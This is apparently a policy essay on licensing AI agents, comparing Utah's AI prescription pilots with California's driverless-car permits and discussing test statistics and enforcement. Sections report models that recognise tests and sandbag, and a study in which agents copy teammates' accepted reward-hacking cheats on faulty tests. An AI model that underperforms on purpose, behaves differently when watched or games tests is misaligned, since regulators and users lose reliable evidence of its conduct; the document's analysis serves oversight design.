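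### Higher and lower pass marks

Legion Health's agreement is narrower and stricter. Its AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines, such as common antidepressants, but not for antipsychotics or benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives). It must pass the case to a human if it finds signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. According to a fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000. They can therefore disagree with it at most four times in the first stage and nine in the second.

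In October 2026 Utah expanded its AI pilots beyond prescription refills. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists three new pilots, for acne treatment, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy. Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026) reports that all three could eventually run without human review.

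Nolla Health runs the acne pilot. Its AI can diagnose mild acne and choose a cream or gel from a short list. It can't prescribe pills, and it must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that prices start at $4.99 a month and that doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients.

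| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 medicines | Renew some psychiatric medicines | Diagnose and treat mild acne |
| Doctors check before sending | First 250 prescriptions in each medicine group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Doctors check afterwards | Next 1,000 | Next 1,000 | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later checks | 5% to 10% a month | Random sample each month | Regular sample |
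| Required agreement with doctors | No figure in the signed agreement | Above 98%, then above 99% | At least 95%, with no missed safety stops |

There are good reasons why the AI with the most freedom to make its own diagnosis has a lower pass mark than the one that repeats a doctor's prescription. The wrong acne cream rarely does much damage, and in the first stage the office requires two independent doctors to approve each prescription. Doctors may also disagree more often about a new diagnosis than about a refill, in which case even an excellent system would miss a 98% target.

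New applicants face more scrutiny than Doctronic did. Outside clinicians and a working group from the state's Medical Licensing Board now review each proposal. The board learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it launched, and demanded its suspension.

### Fewer than 600 renewals

Doctronic's most detailed results cover the first five months. The AI recommended a renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctronic's own doctors approved 91% of the recommendations on first reading and wanted more information about the rest. A second doctor then reviewed those, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate.

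For every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended about 720 renewals, and the first doctor approved 655 of them. The second doctor's approvals brought the total to about 698, leaving 22 that neither doctor supported. The AI referred the other 280 requests to a doctor, and doctors considered about 87 of these referrals overcautious.

The 97% figure is generous because the second doctor saw only the cases that the first had not approved, which could only raise the score. A fairer test would also have sent the second doctor a sample of the approved cases. Neither 91% nor 97% would have met Legion's first pass mark, although Legion's agreement may count a request for more information differently.

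On 22 October, the public radio station KUER published data that Doctronic had reported to the state and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests from January to September, or about a quarter. The pilot has therefore saved doctors much less work than the earlier 72% figure suggests. The AI was not necessarily wrong in the remaining cases, since some people may have given up, failed the identity check or needed a doctor.

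It also leaves most of the AI's work in the first stage. If the office counts only renewals the AI completed, at most two groups of medicines could have reached 250 by the end of September.

Doctronic reports no adverse events, but Perrone reports that doctors were still reviewing every renewal in July, so this result reflects the service as a whole and is little evidence of what the AI would do alone. Both doctors disagreed with the AI on 13 of the reviewed renewals that had safety concerns. In the first stage, a doctor could stop such a renewal before the patient took a pill, but in the second stage the doctor would find it afterwards.

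The state's own update, about three months after the launch, had also been mostly reassuring. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* records no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found ways to exploit the system, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

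### What the pilot has not measured

In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, the Utah Department of Commerce promised a rigorous evaluation of the pilot's real-world effectiveness. The published results show how often doctors agree with the AI, but not whether patients missed fewer doses, had better blood pressure or stayed out of hospital.

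They also lack a comparison group. The office admits in its memo that clinics often approve refills in batches without closely checking each patient's recent tests. If the same reviewers looked at 600 ordinary renewals without knowing who had approved them, they might object to 13 of those as well, or to 40, in which case Doctronic could be safer than the system it replaces, even with its errors. They might also object to only two, in which case Doctronic could be less safe.

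As with nurse practitioners, the answer also depends on what care patients would otherwise get. The memo cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The office considered requiring access to a patient's health record, or a free video appointment, for renewal. It only recommended that Doctronic encourage these and record why patients decline, because a strict rule could exclude people without a doctor. The recorded reasons could show how many users have no doctor.

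Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, anticipated several of these problems in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). She credited the pilot with meaningful safeguards, but Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports her concern about the scarce information on performance and the lack of a plan for an independent evaluation. The state has since begun a review with ten volunteer clinicians. Mello also worried about who would be responsible for errors, since Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability. Her worry was justified, because the office found a clause capping damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Its memo proposed that the clause should not apply to renewals under the pilot.

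TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Mello also warned about "scope creep", in which a company makes big changes to a system after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. An update that made Doctronic's AI less cautious would be a better example than Utah's move from refills to acne diagnoses, which isn't quite scope creep because Nolla needed its own agreement.

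Sara Gerke, Ravi Parikh and Glenn Cohen ask whether the pilot addresses a clinically meaningful problem at all, in a *New England Journal of Medicine* passage quoted in Guts and Growth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*. The pilot's stated aim is to help people who don't take their medicine as prescribed. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of that problem to difficulty getting the prescription. Even if he is right, a quicker renewal won't help someone who stopped taking their pills because the pills made them dizzy.

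Gerke also told the University of Illinois News Bureau that the pilot might violate federal law, and that its future depends on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices. Utah says its agreements affect only state rules and don't interfere with the FDA. That is correct, but it also means Utah can't protect Doctronic if the FDA acts.

### California's three permits

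California divides permission for driverless cars between two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. The DMV has three kinds of permit:

- **Testing with a driver.** A trained employee sits behind the wheel, ready to take over. The company reports crashes and, once a year, how often the driver or the car switched off the automated system.
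- **Testing without a driver.** The company must have a remote link to the car and a plan for dealing with police and firefighters, and must certify that the car can drive itself in the conditions of the test.
- **Deployment.** The public can use the car, but only on the roads and in the conditions that the permit names.

In September 2021, the DMV gave a deployment permit to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Its driverless cars could operate in parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles an hour. This is almost the reverse of a teenager's intermediate licence, which typically restricts driving at night. Quiet streets presumably mattered more to Cruise than daylight, and a car with radar and laser sensors depends less on daylight than a person does.

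California moved more slowly than Utah planned to. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, got its first California testing permit in 2014 and permission to test without a driver in 2018. In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Doctronic's original agreement with Utah would have let its AI send prescription renewals without advance review after 250 patients.

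### How Cruise lost its permits

Within days of that decision, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. Then, on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

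On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to test without a driver and to carry the public. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had shown officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, before the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shown them the whole video. Later, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection but had not told officials about the dragging.

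The suspension returned Cruise to the first stage, where it could still test with a driver. Within days, Cruise stopped its driverless service across the US. In November 2024 it admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following month.

California was able to take one company off the streets without ending driverless service altogether, as a licensing system should allow, and Waymo kept its permits throughout. But Cruise had passed through the same permit stages as Waymo, and those stages had not revealed that its cars might pull over with someone trapped underneath.

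### How safe Waymo's cars are

Waymo's record is much better. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked for the company, compared its crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injuries or deaths. The company's figures up to June 2025 cover 96 million miles and show 91% fewer serious-injury crashes and 80% fewer crashes with any injury.

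Insurance claims analyzed by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re support these results. In 25.3 million miles of driving, Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injury. Human drivers would be expected to have about 78 and 26 over the same distance.

The human figures include people who were drunk, tired or in old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. There are also too few deaths to compare. Americans have slightly more than one road death per 100 million miles, so a driver of average safety could easily cover Waymo's 96 million miles without a death. Still, the difference in injuries is too large for these objections to explain fully.

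It is much less clear that California's permits made Waymo's cars safer. Waymo drove many of its miles in Phoenix, and Arizona lets companies certify their own compliance without going through stages like California's. The crash figures show that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, but not how safe the cars would have been without the permits.

Crash rates also leave out some failures that matter to a city. In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights in parts of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road at about the same time. Copies of an AI agent carry the same risk of shared faults.

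A California law that took effect in July 2026 deals with some of these problems. Police, who previously had no driver to ticket, can now give the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The notice carries no automatic fine, but the company must pass it to the DMV, which controls the company's permit. Emergency services can also order a fleet to leave or avoid an area. Separately, the DMV proposed in April 2025 that companies complete a minimum test distance, 50,000 miles for an ordinary car, before moving up a stage. It also proposed milder penalties than suspension, such as reducing the fleet or banning driving in certain weather.

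### Two ways to earn the next stage

| | Medical AI in Utah | Driverless cars in California |
|---|---|---|
| What the state permits | One company's AI to do listed medical tasks | One company's cars to drive in stated places and conditions |
| What earns the next stage | A number of reviewed cases and, in newer agreements, a minimum rate of agreement with doctors | Testing, a safety case from the company and approval by the DMV |
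| Who holds the data | Mostly the company, which reports monthly to the state | The company, but also police, insurers and federal regulators |
| Withdrawal | No terminated medical pilot so far; two medicines removed from Doctronic's list | Cruise's driverless permits suspended in October 2023 |

Utah's newer agreements have a clearer rule than California's for moving to the next stage. A company needs 98% agreement, and officials can check the count. California has relied more on what companies certify about their own cars, though its regulators can watch those cars on public streets for years before allowing them to run without a driver. An ideal scheme would combine a pass mark with a long record of what happened to people afterwards, which neither state required when it issued its first permits.

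The larger difference is that harm from a bad prescription renewal is easier to miss. A car crash usually leaves a damaged car, a police report and an insurance claim. If a patient's kidneys fail six months after a bad renewal, both the patient and the hospital may fail to connect this to a chatbot. Doctronic has to report harmful outcomes to the state, but only those "of which Participant becomes aware".

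Cruise at first gave the DMV an incomplete account, even though there were witnesses and a video. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency, which had seen the rest of the recording. Utah's office can similarly learn of problems from pharmacists, patients' complaints and now ten volunteer reviewers, but a patient's hospital admission isn't automatically reported through any of these channels.

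## Whether passing a test predicts later conduct

Utah's pass marks protect patients only if an AI system that does well while doctors are checking it keeps doing well afterwards. Licensing authorities have long made a similar assumption about people, and researchers have tested it most thoroughly for drivers.

### Driving tests and teacher tests

American driving tests do not identify dangerous drivers well. The National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (2025) reports that 97% of teenagers pass within two attempts, yet nearly a third of new drivers crash in their first year. The study used a phone app to record speeding, hard braking and distraction among 1,512 learners in Washington State. Learners who failed at parallel parking or parking on a hill were 33% more likely to be high-risk drivers. Other parts of the test, such as overtaking, revealed so little about risk that the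 researchers suggest dropping them.

Overall, the road test predicted risky driving only modestly. The National Academies suggest that novices may drive more safely with an examiner in the car, for instance by not using their phones.

Hazard perception tests, which ask applicants to spot dangers in traffic scenes, also have some predictive value. Horswill, Hill and Wetton found in *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?* that people who failed Queensland's test were 25% more likely to crash within a year, with a range of 6% to 48%. If 20% of those who pass crash in their first year, then 25% of those who fail would. Keeping 100 people who failed off the road for that year would prevent 25 of them from crashing, but it would also keep 75 people from driving who would not have crashed.

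An applicant's earlier failures help predict their conduct after they pass. *Attempts at the practical on-road driving test and the hazard perception test* (2011) followed 20,822 newly licensed drivers in New South Wales. Those who had failed the road test at least four times were 79% more likely to crash than those who passed first time, although both groups got the same licence.

Wisconsin tried letting eligible teenagers skip the road test, and 87% did. Those who took the test had 6% more crashes and 19% more convictions than those who skipped it, according to the local broadcaster WTAQ. The state's eligibility rules meant that the two groups differed from the start, so the test probably didn't make anyone a worse driver. But the result is little evidence that the test kept many dangerous teenagers off the road. The state's transport department wanted to make the waiver permanent, but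 the legislature let it expire, TMJ4 reports.

Tests can still make people safer by teaching them. Claims Journal's *Teens Who Receive Challenging Road Tests May Be Less Prone to Crashes* (2018) describes a study in which a demanding assessment at the end of the learner stage cut teenagers' crash risk by an estimated 53%, a surprisingly large effect for one assessment. In Washington State, hazard training raised learners' average score on a hazard test from 40% to 63%, but they took the same test each time, so some may have just learned the answers. An AI company that knew the questions could teach its system the answers much more thoroughly, so examiners need new questions for every test.

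A test can also change who applies. Angrist and Guryan's *Does Teacher Testing Raise Teacher Quality?* (working paper 2003, final version 2008) found that state tests for new teachers raised pay without a corresponding rise in quality. NBER's *Teacher Certification Raises Salaries but not Quality* (2003) puts the pay increase at 3% to 5%. A test sets a minimum for the skills it measures, but it also takes applicants' time and money, which may deter good candidates in particular. Like Larsen and colleagues, though, Angrist and Guryan measured teacher quality by teachers' own education, not by how much their pupils learned.

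### What 250 clean cases prove

An AI agent can take a much longer test than a learner driver, so we can calculate fairly precisely what a good result means. The earlier calculation for 3,000 forged invoices works for any number of independent cases, *n*. An agent with an error rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of getting them all right, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 divided by *n*. So after 250 cases without an error, we can say with 95% confidence only that the true error rate is below about 1.2%. At that rate, the agent would make about 1,200 errors in its next 100,000 cases.

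An examiner would need about 30,000 error-free cases to rule out an error rate above 1 in 10,000. Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, and at that pace collecting them would take more than 37 years.

Legion Health's agreement with Utah allows its AI to disagree with doctors up to four times in the first 250 cases and nine times in the next 1,000. The table shows how likely a system is to pass each stage, given how often it would agree with doctors in the long run.

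| Long-run agreement | Chance of passing the first 250 | Chance of passing the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 99% | 89% | 46% |
| 98% | 44% | Under 1% |
| 97% | 13% | Almost zero |

A score above 98% in the first stage therefore doesn't establish that the true figure is above 98%. A system with a true figure of 96.4% would have about a 5% chance of passing. The second stage is much better at catching weak systems, but doctors review those cases only after the prescriptions have gone out. A 97% system that passed the first stage by chance would typically handle about 330 more patients before failing on its tenth disagreement.

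Luck matters even more if companies can retake the test. With eight attempts at the first stage, the 97% system would have about a two-thirds chance of passing at least once. A regulator should record every failed attempt and make companies that fail repeatedly pass a longer test.

### When the doctor is the answer key

An AI system can have a high rate of agreement with a doctor and still fail at the most important part of the job, catching dangerous requests. Suppose a doctor would approve 995 of 1,000 renewal requests and refuse five as dangerous. A program that approved everything would agree with the doctor 99.5% of the time and would probably pass both of Legion's stages, while missing all five. Legion's AI must refer requests with certain warning signs to a human, which should prevent this failure, but the agreement rate alone would not reveal it.

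An AI could fail the test even if it were better than the doctor. Suppose the doctor wrongly approves ten of 1,000 requests because he overlooks a dangerous combination of medicines, and the AI catches all ten. If they agree on the other 990, the AI scores exactly 99%, which is too low for Legion's second stage.

The doctor and the AI can also make the same mistake. If a patient forgets to mention a medicine, both may be unaware of it and agree on a renewal that puts the patient in hospital. A doctor who sees the AI's recommendation first may also accept it too quickly.

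An examiner can measure safety more directly by planting dangerous cases in the test. A system would need to catch about 300 in a row to show that it misses fewer than 1% of them. If five in 1,000 requests are dangerous, finding 300 would take about 60,000 ordinary requests. Planting cases is far quicker, but it covers only dangers the examiner has thought of. Hospital records can reveal the others, but only after patients have been harmed.

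### Hundreds of millions of miles

Driverless cars face an extreme version of the sample-size problem because so few deaths occur per mile. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

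A fleet that had some deaths would need to drive much further. If its true death rate was 20% lower than human drivers', it would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of proving it was safer. Injuries are more common, so the same comparison for injuries would take 161 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock were right that companies couldn't produce this evidence before launch, but their timescales assumed a small fleet and a small improvement. Waymo had driven 271 million driverless miles by September 2026 (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). The company reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). That implies about 185 crashes instead of more than 1,000, a gap far too large to be chance. An independent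 study of roughly 50 million miles found 68% fewer crashes (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Proving fewer deaths will take longer. All this evidence comes from cars already driving on public roads without a driver, so a regulator who had required it before allowing them there would never have got it.

The calculation also ignores any evidence an examiner has before the driving starts. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that nobody would build such a car without taking many precautions. It argues that we should ask how much the driving adds to the earlier evidence. The answer depends heavily on how strong that evidence was.

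For example, suppose an examiner thinks an agent is either excellent, with one error in 100,000 cases, or bad, with one in 100. If she starts with a 10% chance that it is bad, 250 cases without an error reduce that to about 1%. If she starts at 50%, the same result leaves a 7.5% chance. Inspecting how a company designed and tested its agent can lower her starting estimate, and so can be as useful as hundreds of extra test cases.

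### Recognising the test

AI laboratories and government institutes have reported that models can sometimes detect when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* cites research on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. An examiner could therefore miss a dangerous ability, or a willingness to break rules if an agent behaves well only during the test.

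Adding cases doesn't solve this. If an agent makes no errors in 30,000 cases but recognises 80% of them as tests, only the other 6,000 show how it behaves when it thinks the work is real. The examiner can then rule out error rates above 1 in 2,000, rather than above 1 in 10,000. Making the test harder to recognise would be better, for instance by slipping forged invoices into the agent's normal work, with the bank ready to block the payments. The National Academies suggest something somewhat similar for learner drivers, who would have to drive part of the test without step-by-step directions.

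### Right once, wrong the next time

AI models are less consistent than people at easy tasks, such as counting the mugs on a table. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

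Models fail less often at ordinary work than these figures suggest, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had got wrong. But 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters for an agent that reads photographs of pill bottles or scanned invoices.

Consistency also varies a lot between models. *EarthRecord* (2026) asked 12 models 226 questions about satellite images, three times each. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on some tries and wrong on others for 13 questions, and GPT-6 Luna for 100. A start-up that switched to a cheaper model after passing its test might lose much of the reliability it had shown.

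Inconsistency is especially dangerous when someone can keep trying. If an agent has a 2% chance of accepting a forged invoice each time it sees it, a criminal who sends the invoice 50 times has a 64% chance of getting paid. An examiner who showed the agent each forgery once would report a 98% success rate, and might not realise that every forgery could eventually work. Examiners should repeat each case and count only the cases the agent gets right every time.

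### Agents that learn from each other's cheating

Even a consistent agent may change its behaviour when it works with others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The agents were told not to write code just to pass the test, but they could report the fault. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. When agents could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

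In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but cheating still spread to 34% of the agents who saw one. Warnings from honest agents did more to limit the spread, especially if they came before anyone had accepted the cheat.

The main results come from one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so we don't know how often agents that pay bills would cheat this way.

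Even so, a test of one agent may not predict how a group will behave. Suppose copies of the bill-paying agent share a log, and one copy pays an unfamiliar company without asking the customer. If the bank accepts the payment, other copies may treat that as permission to do the same. A licensing test should therefore include logs with such mistakes. It should also use the exact instructions the agent will have at work, because a single sentence may change its behavior a lot. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. When the instructions left out that sentence, 4 of 68 agents working in teams cheated. Neither group had a teammate's cheat to copy.

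### Keeping the evidence up to date

One response to these problems is to keep measuring after approval. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies and rules that governments design from the start to produce evidence and change in response to it. Such measurement works best for agents with many customers and badly when a single failure could be catastrophic. With 10,000 households, the bill-paying agent would make 30,000 payments in about nine days, though the bank would still have to find out which ones were wrong.

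An update can make much of this evidence out of date. A company that updates its agent every week might never collect 30,000 cases on one version, so the regulator needs a way to retest with less checking. The company could run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 past invoices. If they made the same decision on 9,950, clerks would have to check only the 50 differences. The new version might be right on 40 of these and wrong on ten. It would then make fewer mistakes overall, but the regulator might still refuse the update if the ten new mistakes were large payments to criminals.

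Retesting a model when it is updated wouldn't catch the kind of cheating Vaid found, because the agents' surroundings changed while the models and the rule against cheating stayed the same. A licence should therefore also require a new test when the company lets its agent work with other agents or gives it access to those agents' records.

Companies could also agree on some changes with the regulator in advance, as the FDA allows for medical software. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they might bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

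A plan for the bill-paying agent might let the start-up update the agent's forgery detection whenever the new version passed a test on 3,000 fresh forgeries. The start-up would still need the regulator's permission to raise the $500 cap. Such plans suit small changes that a company can foresee and control. They fit less well when the start-up rents its model from a developer, because it can't describe a model that the developer hasn't built yet. The plan could still list the tests that any new model must pass before the start-up switches to it.

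## How violations would be detected

A start-up that must retest its agent before switching to a new model could save money by switching quietly. Whether it does depends on what it would lose if the regulator found out, and on how likely that is. The economist Gary Becker built a theory of law enforcement on this idea in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In its simplest form:

expected penalty = chance of getting caught × sanction

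A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it gains more than the expected penalty.

Suppose the start-up behind the bill-paying agent could save $400,000 a year by skipping its retests. The fine is $10 million, but the regulator catches only 2% of such breaches, so the expected penalty is $200,000, half of what the company saves. If the start-up is worth only $5 million, it can't pay the full fine, and the expected penalty falls to $100,000. Raising the fine to $50 million would not increase the expected penalty. Raising the chance of getting caught to 10% would increase it to $500,000, making it cheaper for the company to run the tests.

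NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), from the research arm of the US Department of Justice, also concludes that the chance of getting caught deters people far more than the punishment does, partly because criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes. A company's lawyers know the maximum fine, so the severity of the penalty may matter more to firms than to burglars. Another explanation, given in *Deterrence*, a review of the evidence, is that getting caught brings informal penalties such as other people's disapproval. A well-known bank might therefore fear bad publicity more than the fine, though publicity would be less of a threat to a little-known start-up.

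### Parents, police and New Jersey's decals

Police do little to enforce the limits that graduated licensing puts on teenage drivers. According to NHTSA, the US road safety agency, officers mostly support graduated licensing but don't know the details and give it low priority. Parents are often better placed to enforce the limits. In a study of two states, courts dismissed a fairly large share of the citations police issued.

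In *Compliance With and Enforcement of Graduated Driver Licensing Restrictions*, Curry, Pfeiffer and Elliott (2017) measured how often newly licensed drivers in New Jersey broke the limits on passengers and night driving. They studied 9,250 young drivers in crashes they did not cause, who should be a fairly random sample of the young drivers on the road. These drivers had too many passengers on 8.3% of trips and were out too late on 3.1%. *Promote Compliance with Graduated Driver Licensing Laws*, from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, estimates that this comes to 30,000 to 40,000 trips a day over the passenger limit and more than 15,000 over the night limit.

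Police who attend a crash can check the driver's licence and count the passengers, yet they cited only 10.3% of the violators who hadn't caused the crash and 19.0% of those who had. The chance of a citation on an ordinary trip must be tiny, but roughly nine trips in ten complied with both limits. Most teenagers evidently had other reasons to obey, such as a parent who could take away the car keys.

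In May 2010, New Jersey tried to make violations easier to spot by requiring young drivers under restrictions to put reflective decals on their number plates. Insurance Journal's *Few New Jersey Teens Comply with Driver Decal Law* (2010) reported that the state had sold 59,537 pairs when the law took effect, although at least 250,000 drivers needed them. A pair cost $4, and the fine for driving without them could reach $100. A teenager who thought only about money would have bought the decals only if the chance of a fine was above 4%.

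*Graduated driver licensing decal law* (2013) found that citations for breaking the limits rose by 14% in the decal law's first year and that crashes fell by 9%, sparing an estimated 1,624 young drivers a crash. Over two years, crashes fell by 9.5%. But *Young Driver Compliance With Graduated Driver Licensing Restrictions Before and After Implementation* found almost no change in how often teenagers kept to the limits: breaches of the passenger limit went from 8.68% to 8.31% of trips and breaches of the night limit from 1.75% to 1.71%, differences that could easily be due to chance.

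So if the decals prevented crashes, they did it some other way. Allison Curry, who led the two-year study, suggested in a CHOP announcement that both teenagers and the drivers around them may behave more safely when a decal is visible. The apparent effect may also come from a large campaign of school talks, publicity and police checkpoints, which NHTSA notes New Jersey began in the same year. A study of one state can't easily separate the campaign's effect from that of the decals.

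Identifiers make AI agents easier to recognise, but only if their owners use them. The decals for teenage drivers have the same weakness, since a teenager who leaves them off looks like any other driver.

### Waiting for complaints

Boards that license occupations rarely look for violations themselves. They usually open a case after somebody complains, and the complaint may come from a licensed competitor rather than a customer, as in the early Illinois study.

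People complain only if they notice the harm, connect it with a breach and take the trouble to report it. If half the victims of a payment agent's breach notice their loss, a fifth of those suspect a breach, and a tenth of those complain, the regulator hears about 1% of cases. At that rate, an electrician who broke the rules on all 100 jobs in a year might prompt one complaint. But a fault in an agent could affect 5,000 households in the same week and produce 50 complaints, enough for a regulator to see a pattern. Complaints should therefore work better for detecting faults that many copies of an agent share than for detecting an agent that quietly harms one customer.

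### Five ways to break a capability licence

| Violation | Who could see it | From what record | What could hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence | The bank or pharmacy that receives the request | The agent's identifier, compared with a register of licences | The agent uses the customer's own login |
| Acting outside the licensed function | The bank or pharmacy | Payees, amounts and account types, or the medicines on a prescription | A business uses a household account |
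| Unreported model change | The developer that supplies the model | Usage and billing records | The start-up runs the model on its own computers |
| Missing logs | An auditor | The agent's log, compared with the bank's record of payments | The agent gives advice, which leaves no trace at the bank |
| False reports | The regulator | The company's reports, compared with refunds, complaints and insurance claims | Nobody has noticed the harm |

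In most of these cases, the best evidence belongs to someone other than the licence holder, as California's regulators found with Cruise.

An unreported model change is probably the hardest of the five to spot. The start-up could switch to a cheaper model, and customers would see the same app. The developer would see the change in its usage records but might not know that it broke a licence. A law could require developers to confirm each month which models a licensed company had used. The regulator could also send the agent the same 200 planted invoices every month and look for a sudden change in which ones it paid. Such a change would justify asking questions but wouldn't prove a violation, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

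Sometimes even the organisation using the agent doesn't know about the breach. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests that people in most organisations already use agents without official approval, and that the directors often don't know. A bank with a licence for one agent might have staff in another department using unlicensed ones.

### How an agent could identify itself

A name alone is not enough to identify an agent, since any program can claim to be a licensed one. A digital signature is much harder to fake:

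1. The company that runs the agent creates two linked codes, called keys. It publishes one and keeps the other secret.
2. When the agent asks the bank to make a payment, the company's software uses the secret key to sign the request, including the amount and the time.
3. The bank checks the signature with the published key. The check fails if the sender lacked the secret key or if anyone has altered the request.
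4. The bank looks up the agent in the register of licences and refuses the payment if the licence doesn't cover it or the regulator has suspended it.

The signature shows who sent the request but not whether the customer agreed to it. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers, therefore recommends that a service also check what the customer allowed, and until when, before applying its own limits. The customer should then get a receipt and a way to challenge the result. The service's own limits matter even for a correctly signed request from a licensed agent, because a criminal may have hijacked the agent.

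Parts of this system were already in use in 2026. Loosemore reports that some cloud-based agents sign their web traffic and that payment networks are investing heavily. Early payment schemes combine a signed instruction with a tightly restricted means of payment. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes two maturing standards: the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent Protocol, which lets agents communicate with each other. Companies can manage their own agents' identities with products such as Microsoft Entra Agent ID. In September, NVIDIA announced software that confines each agent to a sandbox and can quarantine one that tries to leave.

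None of these products checks for a licence. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to enter a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent. The fourth step would need a public register that a bank's computers could check in a fraction of a second, and somebody would have to keep it accurate.

It is also unclear what counts as one agent, because agents can copy themselves, split and merge. *How to Count AIs*, by the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel and colleagues, distinguishes "thin" identification, which connects every action to a human principal, from "thick" identification, which separates agents into lasting units with stable goals. Enforcing a capability licence mainly requires thin identification, because the regulator fines or suspends a company. The regulator also needs to know which version of the agent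 acted, so the log should record it.

### Logs, reports and people to read them

A log is useful only if the company can't rewrite it after something goes wrong. One way to prevent this is to give each entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone changes an entry, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. If the company has to send its latest fingerprint to the regulator every hour, it can't secretly rewrite anything more than an hour old.

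This doesn't stop the company from leaving an entry out or writing something false in the first place. An auditor can catch some omissions by comparing records. If the bank made 100,000 payments for the agent last month and the agent's log shows 99,988, 12 entries are missing. A false entry about why the agent trusted an invoice is harder to catch, because the bank has no record of the agent's reasons.

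Incident reports can cover harm that doesn't appear in the logs, and state laws already require them from the largest developers. But a company that discovers its own fault may prefer not to report it. If reporting a fault would lead to a suspension that costs $300,000, and the regulator has only a 5% chance of discovering the fault otherwise, the penalty for hiding it would have to exceed $6 million, which the start-up can't pay. The regulator would probably get more honest reports if reporting did less damage to the company's business. For instance, a company that reports promptly could keep its customers, provided the customers approve every payment until the company fixes the fault. Banks and hospitals could also be required to report incidents, so that the company wouldn't be the only source.

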